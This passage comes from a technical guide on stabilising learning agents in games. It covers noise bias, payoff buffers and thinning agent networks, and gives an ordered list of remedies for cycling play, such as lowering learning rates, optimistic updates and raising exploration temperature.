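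Noise also creates a bias, because cutting off negative values stops errors from cancelling. An action that merely looks better than average gains probability, but one that looks worse by the same amount has no opposite effect. Zhang and Stella prove that play in two-player zero-sum games stabilises in a region around equilibrium, and their bound on the region's size grows with the noise. Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging rewards over a buffer of recent rounds. Their theorem requires a large buffer and a learning rate so small that strategies hardly change while the buffer fills.

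If a larger buffer no longer brings play closer to equilibrium, the main obstacle isn't noise and may be the type of game. In Jordan's game with M = 1, for example, this rule has the same unstable eigenvalues at the equilibrium as the replicator dynamics, so play moves away from it.

### Thinning the network

Removing links reduces the number of influences on each agent, and so lowers the amount of exploration sufficient to guarantee convergence. This amount falls in proportion to the network's spectral radius. It is usually best to remove links from the most connected agents. In the star of 50 agents playing rock-paper-scissors with tie payoffs, cutting the central agent's links from 49 to 16 lowers the T sufficient for convergence from 0.7 to 0.4.

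Removing links changes the game and therefore the agents' payoffs. If agent 1 in Jordan's game no longer responds to agent 3, the cycle stops because the influences no longer form a ring, but agent 1 also loses its only source of payoff. Removing links can even start a cycle. Two rivals that don't explore may settle because they both play against a third agent that does, and removing their links to that agent will make them cycle forever. Groups that lose contact may also settle on different conventions. One should therefore repeat the tests for stability and for multiple outcomes on the proposed network before cutting any links.

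### Which remedy to try first

The order below puts changes that leave the game and its equilibria alone before those that don't.

1. Compare payoffs on the cycle with payoffs at the equilibrium, for each agent and for anyone else affected. If only averages matter and they converge, or if the cycle pays more and everyone gets a turn, leave it alone.
2. Reduce the learning rate and any delay. If the smooth dynamics settle, this may be enough, and it doesn't move the equilibrium. For language models, letting agents exchange messages is a cheap test, though part of the effect may come from the extra text alone.
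3. If the agents can calculate exact payoffs, as in a simulated game, and the game is harmonic, use optimistic updates. They need only one extra stored payoff vector, and they leave no bias.
4. If payoffs are noisy or the game is of another kind, raise T until play settles and then lower it slowly. This has the widest guarantee and only one setting to adjust. In the actor-critic prisoner's dilemma, a moderate amount of the corresponding entropy bonus even removed the trap of mutual defection.
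5. If swings return before the bias is small enough, keep T at a level where play settles and move the reference strategy instead. Do this only if the payoffs stay fixed long enough for several stages.
6. If the game is zero-sum but changes too often for that, try Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, which have no reference to update. Zhang and Stella found that they followed changing payoffs more closely than the regularised replicator did.
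7. Thin the network only if the exploration needed to settle play would make the agents almost random. It is the hardest change to reverse once agents have adapted to it, and some of them may lose payoffs they depend on.
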